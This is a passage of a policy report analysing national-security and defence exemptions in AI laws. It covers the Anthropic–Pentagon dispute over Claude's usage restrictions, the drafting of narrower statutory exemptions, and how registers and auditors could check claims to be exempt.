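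The ceilings understate how much business depends on the government. Agencies also use these models through contractors such as Palantir, and Anthropic's estimate included sales to those contractors. Anthropic had reason to estimate high, because it was trying to show a court how badly it had been hurt, but even a much lower figure would exceed $100 million. But a defence contractor may use the same model to design a missile guidance system and to write advertisements for its civilian aircraft. A developer that wanted only exempt customers would have to prevent the advertising work or stop selling to the contractor.

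The Pentagon also has a reason to keep each supplier's share small. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said relying on a single model had been a mistake, because the leading developer may change every month. In May 2026 the department signed contracts with seven technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). A developer that trained a leading model for this market alone would have to recover the cost from its share of a divided budget, while its rivals spread theirs over millions of private users.

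### Government-only versions

Developers have instead made special versions of their models for government and kept selling the ordinary ones. Anthropic has offered Claude Gov to national security customers since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it differs from the public Claude in its safeguards and usage policy. The public Claude's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov cannot intervene and only records a risk score for each request, which Anthropic cannot see. Its usage policy is also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

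The experience of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why governments want such versions. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. A safeguard that keeps a stranger from getting answers about dangerous germs can also block an epidemiologist. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for the agency's work.

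Selling a special version of a model to the Pentagon does not remove the duties that apply to the public version. The EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to Claude because Anthropic supplies it to the public, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models because of how they train them. A developer would have to withdraw its public model to escape the EU duties, and would lose most of its income. The special version also costs money to build and test.

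Government versions can also be less useful than the public ones. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their inboxes. This is one person's estimate, and other officials were more positive, but it suggests a government that wants the best AI will keep buying from companies with a large civilian business.

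Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a much stricter separation may be necessary, with military AI insulated from commercial models. They are concerned about security because commercial models learn from personal data that could help an enemy find targets, and attackers can extract some of that data by questioning a model. A developer that followed this advice would need separate training data and probably a separate model, instead of an adapted version of its public one. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were far too small to pay for a leading model.

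### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include the "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

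On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

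Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and had shown no real reason to expect sabotage. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government replied that the company could still secretly alter a model before delivery, but Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. She also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

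A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold the label under a 2018 supply chain security law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

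The label therefore remains in force under the 2018 law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. A win may come too late to restore the lost business. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. But the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in the spring, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited.

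The dispute shows that an exempt customer may want fewer limits than the law would have imposed. OpenAI's experience may be another example. In a document obtained by The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final agreement left it out. The Intercept had requested only final documents and received none marked as a draft. It therefore remains unclear whether the Pentagon ever had a binding promise of minimal refusals, though OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for one.

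Anthropic's two restrictions resembled regulation in that they forbade uses the Pentagon wanted to leave to existing law, but they were much weaker than a statute. The company could not enforce them technically or see what the department asked Claude to do. To enforce the restrictions, it would have had to learn of a breach, perhaps from a leak, and then sue over a secret operation. The restrictions also bound the Pentagon only while it used Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

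There is also a serious objection to letting a company set such limits at all. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that an army faces operational uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it for permission whenever an operation needed an exception. If he described the offer correctly, it would be unworkable in combat. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

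That offer would have resolved the dispute if the Pentagon had only wanted different software. The government went much further by banning contractors from all business with Anthropic, the part of its response that is hardest to defend on operational grounds. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

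Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because most of its revenue came from elsewhere, and it still told the court that the government's measures threatened billions of dollars. If the Pentagon had been its only customer, refusing would have meant closing the company. A developer that gives up civilian sales to avoid regulation also gives up much of its power to keep its own limits.

### Military systems in civilian use

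A company that starts with exempt customers may later want to sell the same product to police forces or firms. The AI Act then applies, but Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi told Besliu that by then regulators could no longer fully examine how developers had collected the data and trained the model, or what assumptions they had made.

Suppose the example vendor trained its face-matching system on a defence ministry's photographs from military checkpoints, and most of them showed men of fighting age. The security firm that buys it at stage 3 wants to recognise shoppers, including elderly women. A regulator could measure the finished system's errors on a varied set of faces. This would probably reveal the worst failures, so the complaint is partly overstated. But the test could not show whether the ministry had taken the photographs lawfully, and it could miss failures that nobody thought to test for.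 The regulator might have been able to check both from the original files, but the ministry may have classified or deleted them. The vendor might then have to retrain the system on new data.

Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, argues that military AI does have its own rules, because defence systems must meet "de facto mandatory" standards for procurement, certification and operation. The court record on Claude supports him, at least for the United States. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a top-secret clearance, and the Pentagon tests every new model before using it. An army has good reason to test its equipment, because failures can hurt its own soldiers.

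However, these standards cover whether a system is secure and works for military tasks. An army has little reason to check whether the same system would treat shoppers or job applicants fairly. Some of the frameworks Gambula mentions are also optional. For example, national authorities can choose whether to adopt the European reference system for defence standards, which mainly helps equipment from different countries work together. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, adds that military AI changes constantly and would need continuous monitoring to meet civilian requirements. This is less of a problem for a model like Claude Gov, which stays fixed until the Pentagon installs and tests a replacement.

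The evidence that companies have already moved exempt AI systems into civilian use is weak. Ajanovic says authorities routinely use counter-terrorism surveillance tools on street protesters, but he does not name an AI system that began under the AI Act's military exemption. Indra markets one product for both defence and civilian work, but this does not show that an exempt version came first. HENSOLDT says nobody has used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes, and the computers are not necessarily AI systems. When Besliu asked HENSOLDT about its EU-funded AI project, the company referred the questions to the project's coordinator and the EU.

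In the better-documented cases, the civilian version came first and the military adopted it later. The Israeli military's intelligence unit 8200 has used Google Photos, an ordinary consumer product, alongside face-recognition software from the company Corsight to help identify possible targets. Khlaaf and colleagues describe how AI companies and armed forces adapt commercial models by training them further on military data. The sellers in these cases had to follow civilian law from the start, wherever such law existed.

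The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. The AI Act is recent, most of its high-risk duties do not yet apply, and military contracts are often secret. The EU also has no institution that follows AI systems after a European Defence Fund project ends. The European Commission told Besliu that the fund supports only research and development. A system could therefore pass from an army to a police supplier without any European authority noticing. Companies that find the military market too small to sustain them will have the strongest incentive to sell their systems again.

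## What wording would close the gap?

A legislature could close most of the gap by exempting a security agency's use of a product while still regulating the company that makes it. The agency, not the company, could waive particular duties, and the company would gain nothing by turning away other customers. None of the eight texts compared here does all of this, but together they contain most of the phrases a drafter would need.

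### Eight drafting models

Three of the models are familiar: Illinois's contractor clause, Article 2(3) of the AI Act and the contract clause in California's SB 53. The other five come from different fields. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected hardware and software. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of a government bill, C-27, that lapsed in January 2025. South Korea's AI law and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The European Media Freedom Act protects journalists, including from state spyware. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a human rights treaty that countries outside Europe can join.

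| Basis of the exemption | Can the seller create it alone? | Does it end at the first non-exempt use? | Who must prove it? | Does other law cover what is left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer (Illinois) | Nearly: it needs only a government contract | No, but it never covers work outside the contract | The contractor | Little that binds the contractor |
| Exclusive purpose (AI Act) | Largely, by offering the product only for defence | Yes, for that use | The company relying on it | Data protection law, and the laws of war for the army |
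| Exclusive development or modification (Cyber Resilience Act) | Yes for a purpose-built product, no for a standard one | Unclear | The manufacturer | Only if a member state has its own rules |
| Government control (Canada) | No | It ends when the control ends, even if the purpose never changes | The company relying on it | Privacy law |
| Official designation (South Korea) | No, if officials name each system | Depends on the translation | The company points to the designation | Depends on the field |
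| Conflict with a contract (SB 53) | Only with an agency's help | It covers only the conflicting duty | The developer | The rest of SB 53 |
| Necessity in each case (Media Freedom Act) | No | Each use needs its own justification | The state | The rest of the same article |
| Security activity, subject to human rights law (Council of Europe) | No, because it frees states | It covers only the security activity | The state | Human rights treaties, which bind states |

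Most of these texts contain no rule on proof. For those, the table assumes the ordinary rule that whoever relies on an exception must show that it applies.

### Exemptions a seller can arrange for itself

Illinois exempts a contractor "when working for" a state or local body. The government has to sign a contract, but no official has to consider whether the exemption is justified, so the seller automatically gets it with the sale. The seller has even more influence under the AI Act, because the provider describes the system's intended purpose.

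The Cyber Resilience Act is harder to manipulate in one respect, because its exemption depends on the product's origin. Article 2(7), in the text published by EUR-Lex, excludes products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes". Suppose a company builds a general face-matching program and later decides to sell it only to armies. The program could qualify for exemption under the AI Act, but not under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the company did not develop it exclusively for defence.

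But the origin test has two weaknesses. The Act sets no minimum for a modification, so a manufacturer might change a few settings on a civilian product for an army and call the result exempt. The wording also refers only to the past. If a company develops a sensor for a navy and sells it to an airport three years later, the sale does not change why the company developed it. A regulator could answer that the sale shows the purpose was never exclusive, which is convincing if the company had planned the sale but not if it changed its mind. The phrase "developed, modified and supplied exclusively" would deal with later sales like this one.

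The same article excludes products "specifically designed to process classified information", whoever buys them, so a defence contractor's system for classified documents is excluded just as a ministry's is.

The Act leaves the excluded products to the member states. Recital 26 encourages them to give those products the same protection or better, but a recital creates no duty. By contrast, where civilian industries have their own product rules, Article 2(5) lets the Commission exempt their products only if those rules achieve "the same or a higher level of protection". A drafter could add that condition to the defence exemption, so that a product would be exempt from the general law only if an equivalent military standard applied to it.

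### Exemptions that need an official

Canada's Bill C-27 tied the exemption to control. Section 3(2), reproduced in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), excluded any "product, service or activity that is under the direction or control of" certain office-holders. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) lists these as the defence minister, the heads of the two main intelligence agencies, and anyone else who was responsible for a federal or provincial department or agency and was named by regulation.

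A sale alone might not have met this test. If the defence ministry had commissioned a system and directed the work, the whole project would have been exempt. If it had bought a finished product, it would have controlled its own copy, but it would not have directed the design. It would have been even harder to argue that a system hosted on the company's own servers was under the ministry's control. The wording resembles the defence available to American contractors who do what the government directed.

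The Canadian test did not depend on purpose, however, so it would have exempted recruitment software under the defence minister's control, which the AI Act would regulate. The power to add office-holders was a more serious flaw. A member complained in the House of Commons that the minister could exempt "any provincial or federal commission or body he or she wants" (openparliament.ca, 2022). The bill required a regulation for this, but the government could have used one to exempt a provincial police department, and the products under its control, without asking Parliament.

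The constitution and the federal Privacy Act would still have applied to the federal government, so the Canadian Bar Association's *Bill C 27* went too far in objecting that the exclusion left it "free from any type of check and balance system". Charland and colleagues explain that a companion statute in the same bill covered every organisation that collected personal information in the course of commercial activities. A company that scraped faces for an intelligence agency would therefore generally have had to follow the privacy rules, even though it escaped the AI rules.

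South Korea's exemption requires an official act as well as a security purpose. English accounts of Article 4(2) differ on which AI is exempt. NYCU, a Taiwanese university, describes it as AI "developed or used solely" for national defence or security, while Chambers' *A New Era for AI* has "developed and used exclusively". Anyone who copies the Korean model should choose "and", because under "or", a drone system that an army developed for itself and later lent to a city for traffic control could stay exempt.

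Both versions add that a presidential decree must specify or designate the AI concerned. A decree can name individual systems, which forces an official to examine each one, or describe a class of systems and let companies judge for themselves whether theirs fit. But a list of named products will be hard to keep current when software changes every month, and it may reveal to an enemy what the army has bought. Requiring a decree also doesn't stop a government from exempting too many systems. APC (2025), a network of civil society groups, calls the Korean exemption controversial and lists it alongside the law's lack of any prohibited uses.

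A Korean supplier would not escape regulation by selling to the police. CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) defines high-impact AI to include the analysis of faces and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests.

### Exemptions limited to what is necessary

SB 53's exemption is narrow because it lifts only the duties that conflict with a developer's federal contract. But the developer and the federal government write that contract, and both benefit from a conflict, so they could write one in.

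The Media Freedom Act avoids that problem by making states justify their use of spyware to a judge or another independent authority. While the Act was in draft, several governments wanted a clause exempting national security from Article 4, which restricts the use of spyware against journalists. Press groups and the European Parliament opposed it, and the final article has no blanket exemption. A state must have a legal basis, show an overriding public interest and proportionality in the particular case, and get the authority's approval, normally in advance. The treaty reserves national security to the member states, so a government could still argue that the article doesn't cover its intelligence service. The article also doesn't regulate the companies that sell spyware.

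The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which EDRi, Access Now and other groups endorsed, sought a similar approach for the AI Act. It argued that every national security exemption should depend on strict necessity and proportionality, but its draft article contained no such test. The article provided only that exemptions for systems used by member states would be "without prejudice to the application of Union law" to activities that Union law covers, without specifying which activities those are. For military systems, it exempted only operations within the EU's common foreign and security policy. Read literally, that would have regulated the software used in a purely French operation, which no French government would have accepted.

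Section 26 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 is a more usable version because it applies a necessity test to contractors as well as the state.

The Council of Europe's convention takes a middle course. Under Article 3, states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Vogiatzoglou finds the security exemption hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion, but notes that states remain liable under that treaty and the UN covenant on civil and political rights. This liability protects people against the state but gives them no direct claim against a supplier, since human rights treaties bind governments.

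Drafters should not assume that another law will cover an exempt supplier. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and that outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied requires developers of general-purpose models to have them evaluated. If one of those countries exempted defence suppliers from a new AI statute, the supplier of a military language model might have no legal duties for the model except those in its contract.

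### Five repairs

The most useful change would be to exempt only the agency's use, so that the law still covers the supplier's development and sale. In the AI Act, this would mean removing "placed on the market" from the security exclusion and keeping "used". The change would affect weapons less than one might expect, because the Act's heavy duties apply mainly to a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, biometrics and policing. Missile guidance software is not on the list, but facial recognition software is, and a company is likely to sell that again to civilians.

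Some suppliers will still need relief. A law can grant it only on a written request from a named authority, made before delivery and limited to one system and one use. There is a precedent in American arms export rules, which require an agency's written direction for some deliveries without a licence. The legislature should list the authorities in the statute so that the government cannot add to them by regulation, as Canada's government can.

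A third repair concerns products that are first developed for the military and later sold to civilian buyers. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, who thinks checks at that point come too late, told Besliu that the priority must be safeguards for military systems themselves. A law could follow this advice by imposing some duties from the start of design wherever civilian sale is foreseeable. The Cyber Resilience Act has suitable wording, since it applies to products whose "intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable use" includes a connection to a device or network. A seller can write its own intended purpose, but it has much less control over what a court considers foreseeable. Competitors selling the same product to civilians, or an investor presentation about the airport market, would be good evidence that civilian sale was foreseeable.

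Almost any software has a foreseeable civilian use, so requiring full compliance whenever such a use is foreseeable would leave almost nothing exempt. It makes more sense to require only that a company record what it cannot reconstruct later, which is where the training data came from, what tests it ran and what errors it found. The company could do the remaining compliance work if it ever sold to a civilian.

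The exemption should also expire after two or three years unless the authority renews it. This would partly answer Vogiatzoglou's objection that a threat can change after the sale, because the authority would have to review the exemption. Expiry should affect only new deliveries, because an army cannot switch off its air defences when an exemption lapses.

Finally, the law's outright bans should bind companies that supply exempt customers. The AI Act's exclusion lifts those bans along with its other rules, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned while the Act was in draft that governments could have prohibited systems "resuscitated" for national security. A ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping can apply whoever the customer is, because it governs how a company makes its product. But a ban on using real-time face recognition in public places governs what an agency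 does, and a state may want different rules for catching spies. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions target what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system is capable of, so keeping all existing bans in force would often place no limits on the supplier.

### A sample clause

The following clause combines the five repairs. A "listed body" is an armed force, defence ministry or intelligence service that the statute names.

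> 1. This Act does not apply to a listed body's use of an AI system for national security or defence.
> 2. Before a supplier delivers a system, the head of a listed body may release the supplier in writing from a duty under this Act. The release must identify the system and its intended use, and state why performing that duty would harm national security or defence.
> 3. In an emergency, the head of the listed body may sign the release up to 14 days after delivery.
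> 4. A release covers only copies the supplier delivers to that body for that use. It expires after two years unless the head of the body renews it. Expiry does not affect copies already delivered.
> 5. A supplier that could reasonably foresee civilian or police use of a system must record, from the start of development, the origin of its training data, its tests and its known errors. No release covers this duty.
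> 6. A listed body that intends to use the system for another purpose must first tell the supplier, and the supplier must give it those records.
> 7. No release covers a prohibition on making or supplying an AI system.
> 8. A supplier that relies on a release must prove that it applies. This section does not require anyone to disclose classified information to a person who lacks clearance.

Only the head of a listed body can sign the release, so the seller cannot create this exemption itself. The exemption is deliberately designed to survive a civilian sale. The release covers only particular copies, so sales to other customers do not affect it, and the seller has no reason to refuse them. If the listed body changes how it uses its copies, paragraph 1 no longer protects the new use. Paragraph 6 then requires the seller to help the body comply, a duty that Recital 24 of the AI Act does not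 impose.

Paragraph 2 is the weak point. A ministry that wants to shield its supplier from regulation could sign the same vague sentence every time. The requirement to give reasons will restrain the ministry only if someone with security clearance reads them and has the power to reject them.

### The example vendor

At stage 1, the vendor sells its face-matching system to a defence ministry, whose military searches are outside the Act. The vendor must still meet all its own duties unless the ministry releases it from some. The ministry might have a good reason to keep the system out of a public register, since an entry could reveal which software it uses to guard its bases. It would struggle to explain how testing the software for errors on women's faces would harm defence. The vendor must keep records in any case, because shops and police forces already use such products. It also may not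 supply a tool that fills the database by untargeted scraping.

At stage 2, the vendor must comply fully for the copy it sells to the police, because the police force is not a listed body. Its release for the ministry's copy stays in force. The same is true at stage 3, when the private security firm buys the system to look for shoplifters. If the vendor trained the system on photographs from military checkpoints, a regulator can identify their source from the vendor's records. Refusing to sell to the police and the security firm would have spared the vendor the work of complying for their copies, but it would not have removed any duty for the ministry's copy.

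### Objections to a narrower exemption

European governments would first object that the EU has no power to do this. They would argue that an EU law in effect regulates an intelligence service if it determines which products the service can obtain and makes the head of the service sign a statement of reasons to obtain them on easier terms. They would also argue that national security is hardly the member states' sole responsibility if the EU can impose requirements on every purchase an intelligence service makes.

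The Court of Justice rejected the broadest version of this argument in its 2020 rulings. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law adds that the AI Act regulates a market rather than security policy, and that the EU shares power with its members over freedom, security and justice. These points answer the argument well where the supplier is concerned, but less well for paragraph 2 of the sample clause, which specifies what the head of a service must write. An EU version could avoid this difficulty by requiring the supplier to hold a release and letting each state decide who signs it and how.

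Defence ministries might worry more about losing suppliers. Companies with civilian customers already comply and would keep selling to the military. The companies most likely to give up are small specialists that make something only an army wants, and an army cannot replace them. They would be drawn to allies with looser rules, and the state with the most careful regulation would end up with the worst equipment.

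This burden is real, but the clause limits it. Specialists whose products have no foreseeable civilian use do not have to keep the records, and their products will seldom be on the high-risk list. For the others, the compliance costs that Yew and colleagues cite would matter to a start-up but are small compared with most defence contracts, and the ministry could pay them as part of the price. The ministry would get something for its money, since the AI Act's requirements, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, "mostly ensure that the systems are accurate, robust, secure", which an army wants anyway. Where a military procurement standard already achieves this, the law can accept that standard in place of its own requirements, provided that it protects people at least as well, which is the condition the Cyber Resilience Act sets.

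The secrecy objection is harder to answer. A test file lists a system's failures. Signed releases, taken together, show what a service has bought, from whom and for what purpose, and a foreign spy would rather have that record than any single product. Even a rule that keeps the file at the supplier gives spies another site to break into.

But the supplier's engineers need most of these records to do their work, so the file will often exist whether or not a law requires it. The releases are new, and a service could reasonably insist on holding them itself. A law can also protect the file's contents. Under Article 2(8) of the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, the Act's obligations do not require anyone to supply information whose disclosure would harm a state's essential interests in national security, public security or defence. Such a rule protects secrets without exempting the product.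 It also means that the public will see very little, as would be true of any workable system in this field.

The last objection is about delay in war. Getting a signature from the head of a service can take longer than retraining the software, and soldiers might die while a lawyer drafts the statement of reasons. No benefit to a future shopper or job applicant would justify those deaths.

The sample clause tries to prevent this by never restricting the army's use and letting the release follow delivery, much as the AI Act lets police request permission afterwards in urgent cases. Fourteen days may be too short in a long war, and a legislature could let one release cover all later versions of a system while the fighting lasts. The duty to keep records would remain. A team that retrains a drone detector overnight can record in a few minutes which images it used, and it will need that record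 if the new version fails.

### What needs no treaty change

The EU could adopt all five repairs for suppliers through an ordinary amendment to the AI Act, since the treaty does not require it to exempt suppliers. It could also keep the bans on supply in force. But a ban on what an intelligence service does by itself, with its own software and data, would probably need a treaty change or a new line of rulings from the Court.

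National parliaments have more freedom, because the power the treaty reserves belongs to their states. They could restrict their own services' use of AI as well as their suppliers. The Council of Europe's convention would allow this, since it permits states to exclude security work but does not require them to. In the United States, a state legislature could apply such a clause to its own agencies' suppliers and often to federal contractors too, unless a federal statute prevents it. But it could not regulate how a federal agency uses the product.

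The main obstacle in the EU is political. The governments that widened Article 2(3) in the negotiations would have to agree to narrow it, and they left it unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026. Without new legislation, a defence ministry that wanted better protection could use its next purchase contract to require the supplier to keep records and hand them over.

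## How could auditors and registers check a claim to be exempt?

Regulators could check most claims to be exempt if every company relying on an exemption had to file a confidential declaration, and if inspectors with security clearance compared some declarations with contracts and usage logs. None of the main registers in the EU, Britain or the United States works this way.

A company that believes the AI Act's military exclusion covers its product currently doesn't have to tell anyone, so a regulator has no claim to examine and may not know that the product exists. The Act does require registration for a narrower claim, which relieves a company of only some of its obligations. If a company decides that a recruitment tool on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, it must still register the tool, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports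 that the Parliament and the Council confirmed this duty in their 2026 deal.

### What an inspector needs to know

An inspector has to establish who the customers are, what they use the system for, and whether anyone has since used it for something else. Different parties hold the evidence on each point.

A company's contracts, invoices and delivery records show who its customers are, unless it sells through resellers. Clearview won its first British ruling with testimony about its customers, which an inspector with access to these records could have checked.

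A list of customers proves little about a system's purpose under the AI Act, because an army can buy recruitment software. Auditors can learn the intended purpose from the company's manuals and sales presentations, but they need the customer's logs to see how people use the system. For face matching, a useful log would record the time of each search, the unit that ran it and the reason for it.

Changes of use after the sale are the hardest to find, and an inspection on the day of the sale would not catch them. An army may lend a system to the police without telling the seller, or the seller may reuse a model it trained for the army in a civilian product without telling the army.

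### The EU database

The AI Act provides for a central database of high-risk systems, most of it open to the public. Systems for police, migration and border work go into a secure section. Access to that section is "strictly limited" to the Commission and the national authorities that supervise such systems, according to Recital 131, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The secure section also contains less information, because Article 49(4) requires only some of the fields listed in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

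| Information | Public section | Police and border section |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name and intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
| The data a high-risk system uses and how it works | Yes | No |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, if there is one | Yes | No |
| Declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements | Yes | No |
| Legal ground for claiming that a listed system is not high-risk | Yes | No |
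| Name of the public authority using a high-risk system | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of that authority's impact assessments | Yes | No |

The register's most important omission for checking exemptions is the legal ground. A company that sells the police a face-matching system and claims that the system only does preparatory work must register it, but the entry will not show which of the Act's conditions the company relies on, so a supervisor would have to ask. The original list of fields for public entries, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, also required a short summary of the provider's reasons, but the 2026 amendment deleted that requirement.

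The database has no entries to check yet. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reports that the Commission will not set it up until the second half of 2027. The amendment did not postpone the article containing the duty to register, so the duty may have applied since 2 August 2026, even though the database does not exist yet. But a company could argue that it has nothing to register before December 2027, because the amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system.

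Even a complete database would leave out systems sold exclusively for defence, because they do not have to be registered. The secure section is still a useful precedent, because EU governments agreed to a central record of sensitive police products provided that few people could read it.

### Certificates, transparency records and inventories

Britain keeps a public record of some security exemptions from data protection law. Under section 27 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a cabinet minister or senior law officer can sign a certificate stating that national security requires an exemption from particular duties. The certificate is conclusive evidence of this, although anyone it directly affects can appeal to a tribunal. Under section 130, the minister must send a copy to the data protection regulator, which publishes the minister's name, the date and the text. If publishing the text would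 endanger national security, the minister can have it withheld, but the public still learns that the certificate exists.

The list is incomplete because certificates are optional. A defence contractor can rely on the section 26 exemption without one, and needs it only as strong evidence if someone challenges the claim. A certificate can also describe the data in general terms and cover future processing, so a single one may apply to thousands of uses. The number of certificates is therefore a poor measure of how often organisations use the exemption.

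Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard instead asks the customers, public bodies, to publish what each algorithmic tool does, who supplied it and how staff oversee it. The government made this compulsory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025. The number has grown since. Departments can leave out tools on national security grounds, and police forces don't have to publish records.

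American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 civilian agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. It found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of the 20 inventories. A year later, 37 agencies listed more than 1,700 uses. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whose suppliers are the most likely to claim an exemption, don't have to list individual uses.

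Transparency records can expose a false claim to be exempt. If a company tells a regulator that it sells only to the defence ministry, but an immigration department's transparency record names it as a supplier, the regulator can see the contradiction without access to secret files. The absence of such a record does not prove that the company's claim is true.

### Inspectors who can read secret files

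Inspectors can examine secret files if the law gives them clearance and a place to read them. Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, data protection authorities, or other bodies with the same independence, supervise police AI. Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, sets the terms of their access. When a police force develops its own system, the technical file stays on the force's premises. On request, the force must immediately let the supervisor see the file or take a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it.

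Inspectors could check exemption claims in the same way, but the rule about premises applies only where the police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider. A private vendor keeps its own file, which falls under the Act's general rules on trade secrets and classified information. Those rules let authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" and require them to delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects the vendor, but a supervisor who has deleted an earlier file will find it hard to show that the product's purpose has since changed.

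An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 weakens scrutiny in practice, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The criticism is partly fair, but Article 78 also lists effective inspections and audits among the interests that confidentiality must protect, so a regulator can cite it to insist on access.

More basically, a supervisor has these powers only where the Act applies. The Act has a procedure for testing a provider's claim that a listed system is not high-risk, with fines for companies that misclassify a system to avoid the rules. It has no such procedure for a claim that a system is exclusively military. A vendor that makes this claim can refuse to hand over its file, and the supervisor then has to show that the Act applies without seeing the best evidence.

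Britain also has inspectors for the intelligence services. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who must be a serving or former senior judge, oversees the use of surveillance powers by MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the police and many other public bodies. Judges in the Commissioner's office approve the most intrusive warrants, inspectors read secret files, and a panel of technical experts advises them. The inspectors could find out how an intelligence service uses a face-matching system in an operation they oversee. But their task is to check whether the state uses its powers lawfully, not whether a supplier has correctly claimed an exemption from product law.

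The Commissioner's record also shows how much inspectors depend on the body they inspect. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data on one of its systems since late 2014. MI5 did not report the problem to the Commissioner until 2019, although some of its senior staff had known of it earlier.

Export officials face a similar problem abroad. The US Commerce Department sends staff to visit some foreign buyers before it grants a licence, or after shipment to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be. Since October 2022, the department's policy has been to start placing a buyer on a warning list if a foreign government has blocked a visit for 60 days. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List, the blacklist that includes NSO. These visits work well for chips, which an official can count in a data centre, but badly for software,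 because a customer can copy a program and leave the original in place.

### The White House Accord

Outside auditors will soon examine some of the largest American developers, but probably not their claims to be exempt. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its main promises, each company will set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether these work, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

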